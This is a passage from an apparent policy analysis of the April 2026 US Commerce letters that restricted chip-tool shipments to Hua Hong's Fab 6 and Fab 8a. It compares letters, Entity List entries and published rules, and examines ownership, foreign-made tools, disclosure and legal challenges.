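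A few thousand wafers a month is a small output for a chip factory, but it could supply a useful number of AI chips. A standard 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI chips, so at 3,000 wafers a month Huali could make about 180,000 chips a month, including defective ones. If only a third worked, that would leave 60,000. The actual number depends on the size of the chips, how much of the line Huali gives to AI chips, and above all the yield, or the number of good chips from each wafer.

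Reuters could not determine how efficient Huali's process was. SMIC has more experience at 7 nanometers and uses lithography machines from ASML, but analysts told Reuters that SMIC's yields were still weak. The tape-out is not evidence that Huali's yield is good, because a line can make working prototypes long before it can make chips in volume at a reasonable cost.

The number of sources behind each claim varies a good deal.

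| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Commerce restricted shipments to two Hua Hong fabs | Two people |
| Lam, Applied Materials and KLA received letters | The same sources, as a belief |
| Fab 8a is under construction | Unnamed sources, as a belief |
| Huali is preparing a 7-nanometer process | Four people |
| Huawei is collaborating on it | Three of the four |
| Initial capacity will be a few thousand wafers a month | Two of the four |
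| Biren is using the line for a tape-out | One person |
| SiCarrier and other Chinese suppliers supported the research | One separate source |
| Huawei will move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong | Other unnamed sources, number not given |

Hua Hong, Huali, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to Reuters' questions about the March report. The report's claim about the 7-nanometer process has the best support, with four sources. The department singled out Fab 6 a few weeks later, which suggests that officials believed something similar. But they may have relied on the same people or even on the article, so the letters are not fully independent confirmation.

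Reuters also could not determine which major equipment suppliers had taken part in the development. This is the most important missing fact for judging the letters' effect. Losing access to new American machines and spare parts would hurt Huali badly if it built its 7-nanometer line mainly with American equipment, but less if it relied on SiCarrier and other Chinese companies from the start.

### Which company owns Fab 6

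Reuters described Fab 6 as a plant of Huali Microelectronics, but company filings suggest that more than one company has the name "Huali".

The group's listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, announced in December 2025 that it planned to buy control of Huali Microelectronics. The Shanghai Stock Exchange then asked whether other companies in the group would compete with Hua Hong Semiconductor. The company replied in May 2026 (*华虹半导体有限公司关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复*, 2026) that it would make chips at 40 nanometers and above after the purchase. It said the parent group also controlled a business, identified only as "Company A", that made chips below 40 nanometers with its subsidiaries.

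Huali's website lists Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometer plant, so it appears to belong to the Company A side of the group, outside both the listed company and the Huali company that the listed company was buying. The filing also lists a separate chip manufacturer, Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, which may explain why Reuters' sources referred to Huali. It identifies another manufacturer only as "Company B", which could own Fab 8a, though that is a guess.

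The ownership structure affects how to interpret other evidence. Reuters reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose 12 percent on the day of the March report, although the company probably doesn't own the plant. Reuters also reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for technological upgrades and research at Huali. Readers could easily assume this money was for 7-nanometer chips.

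Hua Hong's fundraising is weak evidence of a 7-nanometer program, since the Huali company in the deal makes chips at 40 nanometers and above. Hua Hong Semiconductor's summary of the deal, *华虹半导体有限公司发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书摘要* (2026), assigns 3.3 billion yuan to upgrading Huali's technology and about 560 million to developing specialty processes. The remaining 3.7 billion, or 49 percent of the total, is for working capital, debt repayment and advisers' fees.

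### The gap in the published rule

BIS already had a published rule on supplying advanced chip factories in China. Officials probably needed letters as well because the rule applies only when an exporter knows certain facts.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's section 744.23(a)(2)(i), an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item will help develop or produce chips at a facility in China and that "production" of advanced-node chips "occurs" there. The rule covers even screws and cleaning cloths, but an exporter that doesn't know about the advanced production doesn't violate it.

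Paragraph (a)(2)(ii) applies to exporters that know a facility makes chips but don't know whether it makes advanced ones. They need a license only for equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 of the Commerce Control List, which covers electronics. That category includes most chipmaking machines but may not include a general-purpose pump or valve.

Neither paragraph clearly covers an exporter that has good reason to think a fab makes only older chips. A toolmaker that had supplied Fab 6 for years might have seen only 28- and 22-nanometer production there. Some of its machines would still need a license for China because of their technical characteristics. For the rest, the toolmaker could argue that it knew the fab's node and that the node was not advanced.

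Fab 8a raises a different problem because an unfinished plant produces nothing. Both paragraphs describe a facility where production "occurs", in the present tense, so a toolmaker could argue that neither applies to a building site. The argument would fail if the toolmaker knew what the owner planned to make there, since awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. But a toolmaker may not have that awareness if the owner's website doesn't mention the plant.

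| What the toolmaker knows about the fab | License needed under (a)(2) without a letter | What a letter can add |
|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Yes, for any item subject to the EAR | Clear proof that the toolmaker knew of the requirement |
| It makes chips of an unknown generation | Yes, for Category 3 equipment, materials, software and technology | Parts and supplies outside those groups |
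| It makes only older chips | No | Any item subject to the EAR that BIS specifies |
| It is unfinished and its future products are unclear | Open to argument | A definite requirement |

A letter lets BIS act on its own finding of an "unacceptable risk" under section 744.23(b), whatever the toolmaker knows. Officials don't have to show that Fab 6 has made a 7-nanometer chip or that anyone at Lam or KLA suspected it would. This is a large practical advantage when a fab is moving between chip generations. Reuters noted that it can be hard to pinpoint which factories make advanced chips. It is hardest before production starts.

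This account of the letters' purpose is an inference, because the provision BIS cited in them is not public. BIS may have cited the military end-use clause in section 744.21 instead of section 744.23(b), especially if officials were worried about Huawei's role. It used that clause for SMIC in 2020 and for chip-design software in 2025.

The March report may have narrowed the gap before BIS sent any letters. A toolmaker that read it could no longer be confident that Fab 6 made only 28- and 22-nanometer chips, but could not be sure that it made 7-nanometer chips, since the report described a process still in preparation. A cautious toolmaker would have concluded that the node was now unknown and that Category 3 machines needed a license under paragraph (a)(2)(ii).

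A less cautious toolmaker could have asked Huali, received an assurance that its machines were for the 28-nanometer line, and shipped them. BIS would then have had to use a newspaper article with unnamed sources to prove that the company should not have believed its customer. A company that received a letter could no longer defend itself by saying it had believed Huali. For machines, then, the letters may mainly have made it certain that a license was required, while for ordinary parts and supplies they may have created a requirement that did not exist before.

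Licenses were unlikely in either case because of the presumption of denial for Chinese companies, although BIS could have written a different policy into the letters.

### Shipments from overseas subsidiaries

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the letters an "overdue and welcome first step". But he told Reuters that they would have an effect only if they covered all shipments from American toolmakers, including those from their overseas subsidiaries.

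His objection is partly about who received the letters and partly about where the machines come from. A letter addressed to a parent company in California might not mention its subsidiary in Singapore. BIS could easily fix this by naming the subsidiaries or writing to them separately.

The machine's origin is a harder problem. An American machine remains subject to the EAR when a subsidiary ships it from Singapore or, as in the Applied Materials case, finishes building it in South Korea. But an etching machine that a subsidiary builds in Malaysia mainly from Asian parts is outside the EAR if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts and no foreign direct product rule covers it. A letter under section 744.23(b) does not apply to such a machine.

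McGuire's objection is therefore strongest for toolmakers that have moved real manufacturing abroad, and it could grow stronger over time, because a company that expects more letters has a reason to design machines with fewer American parts and build them elsewhere. This is slow and expensive, and customers have to test a machine from a new factory before they trust it. A toolmaker could not reroute its Fab 6 orders in a few weeks unless the foreign production line already existed.

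BIS has two ways to close more of the gap. It can use the version of the clause in section 744.6 to restrict how American companies and citizens support a fab, even when the goods are foreign. For example, an American parent company could need a license to approve a sale by its foreign subsidiary, though a subsidiary that handled everything with foreign staff might still avoid the restriction. BIS can also widen the foreign direct product rules so that more foreign-built machines are subject to the EAR, but it must do that by amending the regulations, not by sending a letter to one company.

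It is not known whether the April letters mentioned subsidiaries or the activities of US persons. McGuire was commenting on the day of the report and did not claim to have seen any of the letters.

### Japanese, Dutch and Chinese substitutes

Even if a letter stopped every shipment of American machines, Hua Hong might order from other suppliers instead. Freifeld wrote that the company might be able to replace the tools with foreign or Chinese ones. FDD named ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan as companies that have continued to do business with Chinese chipmakers.

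Tokyo Electron is a more useful substitute than ASML because it makes etching and deposition machines that compete directly with those of Lam and Applied Materials. ASML's lithography machines can help Huali reach 7 nanometers, but they cannot replace a missing etcher.

The same distinction applies to news about Chinese lithography. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cited reports in July that a Chinese immersion lithography system had entered mass production. Immersion machines project light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns, and SMIC uses ASML's version for its 7-nanometer chips. A factory can mass-produce such a machine before any fab has used it to make 7-nanometer chips with a good yield. If the Chinese machine works well, it weakens Dutch controls more than it weakens the April letters.

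Chinese makers of other tools are growing quickly. Several, including Naura, AMEC and Piotech, had record revenue in 2025, according to Morales in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker*. He attributed their growth to the export controls, which had forced Chinese chipmakers to buy more equipment at home. But revenue is only indirect evidence of what the machines can do, because most Chinese fabs make older chips and can use less precise tools. SiCarrier's reported work at Fab 6 is more relevant, but the report comes from a single unnamed source who did not describe how the company's machines performed.

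Hua Hong Semiconductor told the Shanghai exchange that moving below 40 nanometers takes simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography, with new materials and greater precision in each. The company was arguing that its older fabs could not compete with the group's advanced ones, but its explanation also gives a reason to expect difficulties. Deposition and etching are the main business of Lam and an important part of Applied Materials'. KLA's inspection machines are probably even harder to replace, because fewer companies make comparable ones.

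Even an adequate substitute takes time to install and test. Replacing whole machines in a process that Huali was still developing could take longer than the three to nine months estimated for replacing American chemicals and parts at SMIC South, because engineers would have to adjust the steps before and after each new machine. But Huali had not yet started volume production, so it could choose different machines for its expansion without shutting down a working 7-nanometer line.

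American policymakers who accept the substitution argument mostly want allies to join the controls. FDD recommended that Washington work with Tokyo and Amsterdam to close gaps in their rules, and suggested raising the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule to restrict foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in early April, before the letters. TrendForce reported that the bill would name Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and leading Chinese memory makers as restricted entities and press allies such as the Netherlands to align with US controls.

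### Sales and share prices

One of Reuters' two sources said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were supplying a plant under construction or one retooling for more advanced chips. These descriptions match Fab 8a and Fab 6. The source did not give a time period for the losses or explain how the estimate was calculated.

Hua Hong Semiconductor's building plans allow a rough check of the estimate. The company expects to spend about $6 billion on Fab 9B, a new plant in Wuxi that will mainly make 40-nanometer chips. Equipment for advanced chips costs more, so a full-size advanced fab could well bring American toolmakers billions of dollars in orders over several years, though a line at Fab 6 that can process a few thousand wafers a month probably could not. The estimate therefore depends largely on how big Fab 8a will be and how many of its machines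 would have been American, neither of which is public.

Lam's revenue figures are the closest thing to evidence that the letters had an effect. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 34 percent in the March quarter to 26 percent in the June quarter, and the letters arrived about three weeks into the June quarter. Lam's sales in China must have fallen unless its total revenue grew by at least 31 percent from one quarter to the next.

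The drop alone does not show that the letters were responsible. Lam supplies many Chinese chipmakers, whose orders rise and fall as they finish one fab and start the next. Sales to two Hua Hong plants would have to be a large part of Lam's Chinese business to explain the whole drop, and Fab 8a may not have been ready for machines. The quarterly share does not separate Hua Hong from other customers, or sales blocked by a letter from sales a customer postponed.

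Share prices are even less informative. On April 28, Lam closed down 3.1 percent, KLA 4.7 percent and Applied Materials 5.8 percent, but toolmaker shares were falling before Reuters published its report. The losses also do not match the companies' dependence on China. According to TrendForce, China had recently provided about 35 percent of Lam's quarterly revenue and about 30 percent of Applied Materials', yet Applied Materials fell almost twice as far.

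### Hua Hong's response

Hua Hong Semiconductor held its quarterly results call on May 14, a little over two weeks after the Reuters report. An analyst from Huatai Securities asked about equipment deliveries for the Wuxi expansion. The chairman, Peng Bai, replied that he did not see "any impact" from US export controls on buying equipment for Fab 9, according to a machine-made transcript that 業績會第一現場 (2026) posted as *華虹半導體2026Q1業績直播*. He added that the company was getting the machines it needed on time, despite press reports over the previous couple of months. At one point the transcript reads "now been impacted", but the rest of the answer makes clear that he said "not".

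Bai's answer is credible for Wuxi but has little bearing on the letters, because both fabs in the April report seem to lie outside the company he was speaking for. The first machines for Fab 9B were not due until the fourth quarter, and a 40-nanometer plant is well outside the advanced-node category. His statement does suggest that toolmakers had not stopped supplying the whole Hua Hong group out of caution, which some might have done after receiving a letter that mentioned Huali.

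Later that month, Hua Hong Semiconductor warned investors in its summary of the Huali purchase that other countries had restricted chipmaking equipment, materials and technology, and that worsening trade friction could hurt Huali's operations. The warning does not mention the letters. If they had covered the Huali company in the deal, investors would have had good reason to expect something more specific. The omission is only weak evidence that BIS was targeting another part of the group, because BIS does not notify the foreign customer and Hua Hong may not have known the letters' terms.

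In September, Hua Hong Semiconductor, also known as Hua Hong Grace, completed the issue of shares to buy 97.5 percent of Huali Microelectronics (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). In November, Li (2026) reported in *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* that the company had record revenue in the third quarter and that profit had risen 147.1 percent. Demand for AI equipment was helping even a maker of older chips, since AI servers need many power-management chips. These results do not measure progress at Fab 6, for the same reason that Bai's answer does not. It is not publicly known whether Huali is meeting its target of a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026.

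### Beijing's response and later US measures

China's first reaction was mild. According to Morales, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, asked about the halt, said China hoped the United States would help stabilize global industrial and supply chains and keep trade running smoothly. President Trump was due in Beijing about two weeks later to meet President Xi Jinping, so both governments had a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

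The choice of target suggests that the letters had a security purpose, since the two plants were linked to 7-nanometer production, while the ethane letters had covered a raw material for plastics. But with Trump's visit to China approaching, the letters may have been meant for bargaining, like some of those sent in 2025. Bai, speaking during the visit, expected the trade environment to relax further. Months later, no withdrawal of the Hua Hong letters is publicly known, though officials could still have hoped for a concession that they did not get.

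China protested more sharply about other American measures than about the letters. On June 4, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls and seriously undermining semiconductor supply chains. The spokesperson was answering a question about a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" for chips, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). On May 31, BIS had confirmed that exporters need licenses to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. That guidance, which Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes, covered finished chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, not tools for Hua Hong.

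On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion", said they went against understandings between the two governments, and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

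In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also required licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule made it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption that certain advanced chips need a license when the designer is in a restricted country. The agency did not mention Hua Hong or new limits on chipmaking tools in its summary of the rule.

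The foundry provisions could still affect Huali indirectly. A Chinese designer that cannot use TSMC has to find a domestic factory, as Biren reportedly did after 2023. Each restriction on foreign foundries therefore gives Chinese designers more reason to pay for 7-nanometer capacity at SMIC or Huali, even though the letters are meant to slow the growth of that capacity. The added revenue gives the two foundries more money to spend on replacing American tools.

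As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known rule or entity listing aimed at the two Hua Hong fabs, and no known withdrawal of the letters. More than 220 days had passed since the letters were sent, compared with 84 days between the SMIC letters and SMIC's listing in 2020. BIS does not normally publish individual license decisions, so it could have approved some shipments to Fab 6 or refused them all without outsiders learning of it.

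## Letter, entity listing and published rule compared on the Hua Hong case

Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was on the Entity List when the Commerce Department sent its letters in April 2026. FDD wrote on April 29 that neither company was under trade sanctions. Two weeks later, the Prague Security Studies Institute's briefing *Hua Hong* (2026) found that Hua Hong was not on any government blacklist. The Pentagon had reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its "1260H list" of businesses connected to the Chinese military, but had not done so. That list mainly limits what the Pentagon buys and does not require exporters to get a license.

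Some of the companies connected to Fab 6 were already on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 parties, including the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier. BIS listed SiCarrier because it saw a significant risk that the company would help Huawei support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home. If Reuters' sources are right that Huawei is working with Huali on a 7-nanometer process, the End-User Review Committee could have listed Huali for much the same reason.

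BIS could therefore have used any of its three instruments. In a listing, it would have named the companies that own Fab 6 and Fab 8a. In a published rule, it would more likely have described a type of factory, for example by extending section 744.23 from fabs where advanced production "occurs" to fabs preparing for it. Such a rule would also have restricted every other Chinese fab in the same position.

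| | Letter | Entity listing | Published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Each supplier that receives one | Every exporter dealing with the listed company | Everyone whose goods or conduct fit the description |
| Time to take effect | Immediately | Often the day BIS files it for publication, after a committee vote | Days after filing, but usually after months of drafting |
| Items covered | Those the letter specifies, if they are subject to the EAR | Those the entry specifies, often everything subject to the EAR | Those the rule describes |
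| Foreign-made items | Only those already subject to the EAR | More chip tools, if the entry has a "Footnote 5" mark | BIS can bring more of them under the EAR |
| Who can read it | The recipient, and anyone it chooses to show | Everyone | Everyone |
| Reasons given | A finding of risk; BIS need not show its evidence | A short public statement, usually without evidence | A public explanation of the policy |
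| How it is contested | Appeal within BIS; very limited court review | Request to the committee; very limited court review | Public comments; very limited court review |
| How it ends | BIS withdraws or replaces it | Unanimous committee vote, then a published amendment | Another published rule |

A letter saves mainly drafting time, since BIS can put a finished rule into force within days. It filed the remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters could read the text during those three days, and qualifying shipments already on their way had another 30 days. A toolmaker with a machine ready to ship could use a gap like that to send it before a rule takes effect.

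Rule writers also have to set a threshold that companies can identify on their own. In the November rule, the license requirement begins when a data center gives companies from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the combined score of about 2,400 Nvidia A100 chips. For a fab moving to a newer node, officials would have to decide whether preparation starts with the first equipment order, the first test wafer or something else, and suppliers would have to find out whether it had happened. BIS doesn't have to define that starting point in a letter because it can name Fab 6.

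### Footnote 5 and foreign-made tools

The choice of instrument matters most for machines built outside the United States, which is why Chris McGuire objected that the Hua Hong letters had to cover the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. A letter under section 744.23(b) cannot control a machine that is outside the EAR, but a foreign direct product rule can bring it under the EAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under the EAR if its maker used specified American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory was itself a product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential. Each rule applies only to certain products and certain buyers or destinations.

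Footnote 5 is a mark in an Entity List entry that activates a direct product rule written for chip tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in December 2024 and applied it to nine of the new parties and seven existing entries. BIS says the mark is for companies that the committee has found to be involved in making or developing advanced-node chips, or at risk of becoming involved. A foreign-made machine in certain categories can then be subject to the EAR if it is going to one of these companies. Under a related provision, some machines can also be subject to the EAR because they contain American parts, even in amounts that would otherwise be too small to count.

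Even then, whether the seller needs a license depends on where the machine ships from and where the seller is headquartered. *License requirements that apply to entities*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the combinations. Suppose BIS had given the owner of Fab 6 a Footnote 5 entry, and an American toolmaker wanted to send it an etching machine built in Malaysia mainly from Asian parts. If the machine met the direct product test and was in one of the listed categories, the toolmaker would need a license under the entry but not under a letter.

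Tokyo Electron could ship a competing machine from Japan without a US license, and ASML could do the same from the Netherlands. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists both countries as exempt, along with others including Australia, Canada, Germany and Italy. A company from one of these countries that ships from a country like Malaysia needs a license for machines in category 3B993 of the Commerce Control List, but not for other chipmaking equipment on the list.

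South Korea is not on the exempt list, but it belongs to a wider group of partner countries that the EAR treats more leniently than Malaysia. A machine made there needs a US license only if it is in category 3B993 and South Korea has no equivalent control on it. This applies to an American company's Korean factory as well as to a Korean toolmaker. A Footnote 5 listing would therefore answer only part of McGuire's objection, because it would cover many machines that American companies build in Southeast Asia but fewer of those they build in South Korea.

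The text appears to cover some sales inside China. A Chinese toolmaker would need a US license to deliver a machine to a Footnote 5 fab if the machine met the direct product test. BIS has few practical ways to enforce this when both companies are Chinese and the machine never leaves the country.

BIS cannot get the same result by writing "Footnote 5" in a letter, because the direct product rule depends on the mark in the published list. The version of the is-informed clause in section 744.11(c)(3) comes closer to a private listing. It lets BIS inform an exporter that specified items need a license for a certain party. BIS needs the same grounds and the same kind of evidence as for a listing, and must act in line with the committee's decisions. It must also state in the notice which license exceptions are unavailable and how it will review applications.

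The April letters could have been issued under this clause, though no public evidence suggests it. If they were, the departments probably voted on them, and goods in transit had to stop, because the EAR lists section 744.11(c) among the notices with that effect. But the clause applies only to exports and transfers under the EAR, so it would not cover a foreign-made machine outside American jurisdiction.

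A Footnote 5 listing can also be more lenient than a letter. Section 744.23 exempts items going to a Footnote 5 company from its general license requirements for advanced fabs, and the company's Entity List entry applies instead. Wuhan Xinxin, a Chinese chip manufacturer that BIS listed in December 2024, is the closest model for Huali. BIS said it posed a significant risk of becoming involved in advanced chips, but did not accuse it of making them. BIS let suppliers use a new license exception for "restricted fabrication facilities", which covers some less advanced equipment, and postponed compliance with the Footnote 5 requirements by 29 days. A letter about Fab 6 could have required a license for the same equipment immediately.

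### Naming the right company

A listing works only if BIS names the right company. Fab 6 seems to belong to a part of the Hua Hong group outside the publicly traded company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, so listing Hua Hong Semiconductor might have missed the factory. US Treasury sanctions avoid this problem by automatically covering companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, but BIS's lists historically have not done this, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains.

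BIS adopted a similar 50 percent test for the Entity List in its "affiliates rule" of September 2025. Under the rule, a company faces the same license requirements as its listed owners if they hold at least half of it, directly or through other companies. BIS adds the stakes of listed owners together, so two stakes of 30 and 25 percent would be enough.

If the affiliates rule were in force, BIS could list Hua Hong's parent group and cover every company in which the group owned at least half, without working out which subsidiary operated Fab 6. That listing would also restrict much that officials may have wanted to leave unrestricted. If the parent group held at least half of Hua Hong Semiconductor, for instance, the listing would cover both that company and its subsidiary Huali Microelectronics. The rule depends on ownership rather than control. The parent says it controls "Company A", the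 business that makes chips below 40 nanometers, but a shareholder can control a company with less than half the shares, so the rule might not cover Company A.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for less than six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year on November 10, 2025. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) describe the suspension in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* as part of a US-China trade deal and note that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted. Just before the year ran out, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. It said it had not yet considered the public comments on the rule and would do so in future rulemaking.

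On November 9, 2026, China's commerce ministry made a matching move, extending its suspension of measures against certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). In April 2025 it had barred 11 American entities from trading with China or making new investments there. The ministry linked the extension to the latest round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is due to return in January, though that probably depends on those talks.

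BIS could also put a factory's address on the Entity List, so that goods sent to any company using that address would need a license. But officials would first have to find that the address presented a "high diversion risk", a test better suited to an office shared by front companies than to a chip factory. With a letter, BIS doesn't need to list the address, because the toolmaker knows where it is sending its machine.

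### Who finds out about a letter

Section 1761(h) of the 2018 Act limits what officials can release about individual companies' exports. It protects information the government obtains through license applications, as well as the licenses themselves, decisions on them and evidence from investigations. Officials can release such information only if the Commerce Secretary determines that doing so is in the national interest. The section does not clearly cover an is-informed letter, since BIS writes it before anyone has applied for a license. BIS could argue that the letter relates to its licensing decisions, or refuse a request for it under another exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

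The provision does not prohibit the recipient from disclosing the letter. Enterprise Products Partners published its ethane letter in full, and Nvidia and Cadence described theirs to investors. Securities law determines whether a listed company must disclose a letter.

American companies must report certain events to investors within four business days on a Form 8-K. A new license requirement is not one of those events, though companies can report it there voluntarily. In their quarterly and annual reports, they must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their business. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A letter that puts a few million dollars of sales at risk might not be material to a company as large as Lam Research.

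A company's statements also must not mislead investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate the main federal rule against securities fraud, but complete silence does not. A toolmaker could face a lawsuit if it warned of possible new restrictions on Chinese customers after it had already received a letter imposing them, and the affected sales were material.

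Applied Materials' filing for the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, the same week as the letters, refers to new licensing requirements in general terms but mentions neither Hua Hong nor a letter. The company may not have received a letter, or it may have considered the effect too small to describe. Its quarterly revenue was $7.9 billion, so even $100 million in lost orders would have been only about 1 percent. The filing therefore does little to confirm or refute the belief of Reuters' sources that the company received a letter.

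Suppliers that did not receive a letter have even less information. For example, an American company might make general-purpose vacuum pumps that are outside Category 3 of the Commerce Control List and do not otherwise need a license for China. Section 744.23 requires a license for these pumps only if the company knows that Fab 6 makes advanced-node chips. The company could read the Reuters reports, make inquiries, remain unsure and still ship the pumps lawfully. A competitor that received a letter from BIS might need a license for an identical pump. If BIS had added the fab's owner to the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR, both companies would have needed a license.

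Congress can learn about letters more easily than the public, but only if someone asks. Under the 2018 Act, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can obtain information that the confidentiality provision protects. An August 2025 law, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, also requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on applications to export to certain restricted companies, including what the goods were and whether officials approved the sale.

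The 2025 law covers companies on the Entity List or the separate Military End-User List that are located or do business in an arms-embargoed country such as China. A company that BIS has restricted only by letter is on neither list, so the department does not have to include license applications for Fab 6 in the annual report, although it must include those for SMIC. Officials who wanted to approve sales without attracting attention in Congress would have a reason to prefer letters to a listing.

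### Challenging a restriction

Federal agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires them to seek public comments on new rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack support. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of that law, including the rulemaking procedures and the usual standards for court review. BIS cited this exemption when it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule without asking for comments. The exemption covers letters, listings and rules, so a company has little more access to the courts when a control is published than when it is imposed by letter.

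Companies can still argue that BIS has exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The leading Entity List case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in July 2022. BIS had listed the company, a textile manufacturer in Xinjiang, over allegations of forced labor. The company asked the court to suspend the listing, arguing that the 2018 Act did not allow listings on human rights grounds.

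The court refused. Ordinary review was unavailable, so the company had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the law, not just offer a better reading of the statute, and the judges thought it unlikely to succeed. The standard would be even harder to meet for a letter under section 744.23(b), which contains few clear limits. A toolmaker might have a case if the wrong official gave the notice or if BIS tried to restrict a machine not subject to the EAR, but it would have little chance if it merely disagreed that the risk at Fab 6 was "unacceptable".

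The Pentagon's lists are easier to challenge because the ordinary law on court review applies to them. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company, after finding the Pentagon's evidence inadequate. If the Pentagon put Hua Hong on the 1260H list, the company could ask a court to examine the evidence, but the listing would affect its supply of machines less than the letters do. Constitutional arguments are more useful to an American toolmaker than to a Chinese fab, because American courts generally don't grant due process rights to foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States.

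The recipient of a letter can first appeal within BIS. It has 45 days under Part 756 of the EAR to write to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the agency that sent the letter and whose decision is final. Hua Hong could argue that the letters harm it directly, but it would struggle to contest a document it may never have seen.

None of the companies that disclosed letters between 2020 and 2025 is known to have challenged one in court. The time a lawsuit takes would by itself discourage them. The appeals court ruled about a year after the textile company sued, whereas Cadence's restriction ended after 40 days, before its deadline for an internal appeal. A toolmaker that needs hundreds of licenses also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that grants them. The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that recipients consider the letters lawful.

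The practical way to object to a published rule is to submit comments. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on how the November 2026 rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers. BIS receives such comments from companies with conflicting interests and can correct a mistake that affects all of them. A letter's recipient can report only the problems it sees in its own business.

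### The case for letters

Speed is the advantage supporters mention most. Jack Burnham, who wrote the FDD brief on Hua Hong, described letters as a way to quickly stop sales to specific foreign customers. He wanted the Commerce Department to keep acting against American sales of chipmaking equipment to leading Chinese companies. McGuire also welcomed the April letters.

The argument is strongest for a fab that is still buying equipment. A machine that reaches Fab 6 before a rule takes effect can run for years, as many older American machines still do at SMIC. If officials learned in March that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer line, waiting until autumn for a rule could have allowed important machines to reach the line first.

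Letters are also more precise. BIS could restrict two factories and leave alone Hua Hong's plants for older chips, such as those in Wuxi. BIS could also write a narrow Entity List entry, but it would have to identify the right company in public and defend the choice within the committee. A more precise restriction lets American toolmakers keep selling to customers that officials do not consider dangerous.

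The Office of Technology Assessment's older argument, that publishing a name can expose intelligence sources, applies more to Fab 8a than to Fab 6. Naming Fab 6 would have revealed little, since Reuters had already reported the 7-nanometer plans. But Fab 8a was not on Hua Hong's website, so a public notice naming it would have shown the company that American officials knew about the plant, which the April leak revealed anyway.

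The diplomatic argument rests on how Beijing has reacted to different measures. China protested only mildly about the Hua Hong letters and more sharply about the published rule of November 2026. It reacted much more strongly to the affiliates rule, announcing sweeping controls on rare earths less than two weeks after BIS published it. In November 2025 each government suspended its own measure. The comparison is imperfect, because the published rules affected many more companies and the letters came just before President Trump's visit to Beijing. Still, a government that wants to restrict two factories without disrupting a summit has good reason to do it by letter.

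### The case against letters

BIS could have added the fabs' owners to the Entity List and bound every exporter within weeks, without a long rulemaking. That would have avoided the unequal treatment that the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer described in 2023. BIS could also have reduced the problem without publishing anything by writing to every major American supplier of chip tools. It is unclear how many suppliers BIS left out in April.

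In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) argued that restrictions on individual companies could not keep pace with China. He wanted country-wide controls on all equipment capable of advanced production, and warned that existing gaps let Chinese fabs keep buying allied tools while American companies lost market share. By this reasoning, neither a letter nor a Footnote 5 listing for Huali would be adequate, since BIS would need another one for the next fab.

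A country-wide control would spare officials the difficult task of working out which factories are moving to 7 nanometers. It would also cost American toolmakers far more, because much of the equipment that can make advanced chips can also make older ones. Unless Japan and the Netherlands adopted the same policy, Chinese fabs could move many of the lost orders to Tokyo Electron and other foreign suppliers.

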